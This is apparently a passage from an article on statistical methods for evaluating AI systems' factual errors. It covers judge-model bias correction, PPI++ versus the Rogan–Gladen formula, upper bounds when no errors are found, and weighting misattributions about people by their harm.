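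Comparing two systems is riskier than measuring one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity widened that gap to 33 points, because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers. An evaluator comparing two search assistants should therefore run a separate swap test on each one's claims and report the sensitivity and specificity with their confidence intervals.

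Fiedler got better results from PPI++, in which people label a sample of each system's own answers and the judge's verdicts on the rest make the estimate more precise. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found it more efficient than the older Rogan–Gladen formula. But methods of this type need a labelled sample with the same share of errors as the system's output, so swapped claims can't serve as that sample. The Rogan–Gladen formula is more practical when real errors are too rare to collect, provided the swaps resemble real errors.

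An evaluation that finds no errors also needs an upper limit on the error rate, which the earlier rule gives as 3 divided by the number of claims. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for complications they haven't yet seen. If an evaluation finds no errors in 300 independent claims, the limit is about 1 percent, assuming the evaluator would have noticed every error. With a checker whose sensitivity is 0.60, the limit is about 1.7 percent.

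### Weighting errors by harm

A plain error rate gives a misattributed birthplace the same weight as a misattributed criminal conviction. Suppose system A makes 30 misattributions in 1,000 claims, all of them birthplaces, and system B makes 10 in 1,000, all of them convictions. B's error rate is a third of A's, but most people would rather be given the wrong birthplace than someone else's conviction.

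The evaluator can give each error a weight and divide the sum of the weights by the number of claims. With a weight of 1 for a birthplace and 20 for a conviction, A scores 30/1,000, or 0.03, and B scores 200/1,000, or 0.20.

Khairy and colleagues report the severity of failures as well as their rate, which changes how types of meeting compare. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 3.4 percent of questions about parliamentary sessions and 7.0 percent of those about product design meetings. But 41 percent of the parliamentary failures were severe, compared with 22 percent of the product design failures, so severe failures were about equally common, at roughly 1.4 and 1.5 percent of questions. The severity scale measures how badly an answer departs from the transcript or how much it omits. It does not measure harm to people, so an evaluator of claims about people would need a different scale.

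One objection is that such weights are subjective. Nothing in the data shows that a falsely attributed conviction is 20 times as bad as a wrong birthplace, and an operator could choose weights that make its own system look better. Harm also depends on circumstances, since a wrong birthplace could matter a great deal to someone whose citizenship is in dispute.

The objection is a good reason not to publish a weighted score alone, but it doesn't favour the plain rate, which is also a weighted score, with every weight set to 1. An evaluator can define the categories and weights before seeing any results, publish the number of errors in each category, and show how the conclusion changes with the weights. In the example, B is worse whenever a wrong conviction counts for more than three wrong birthplaces, so people who disagree about whether the weight should be 10 or 100 can still agree that B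 does more harm.
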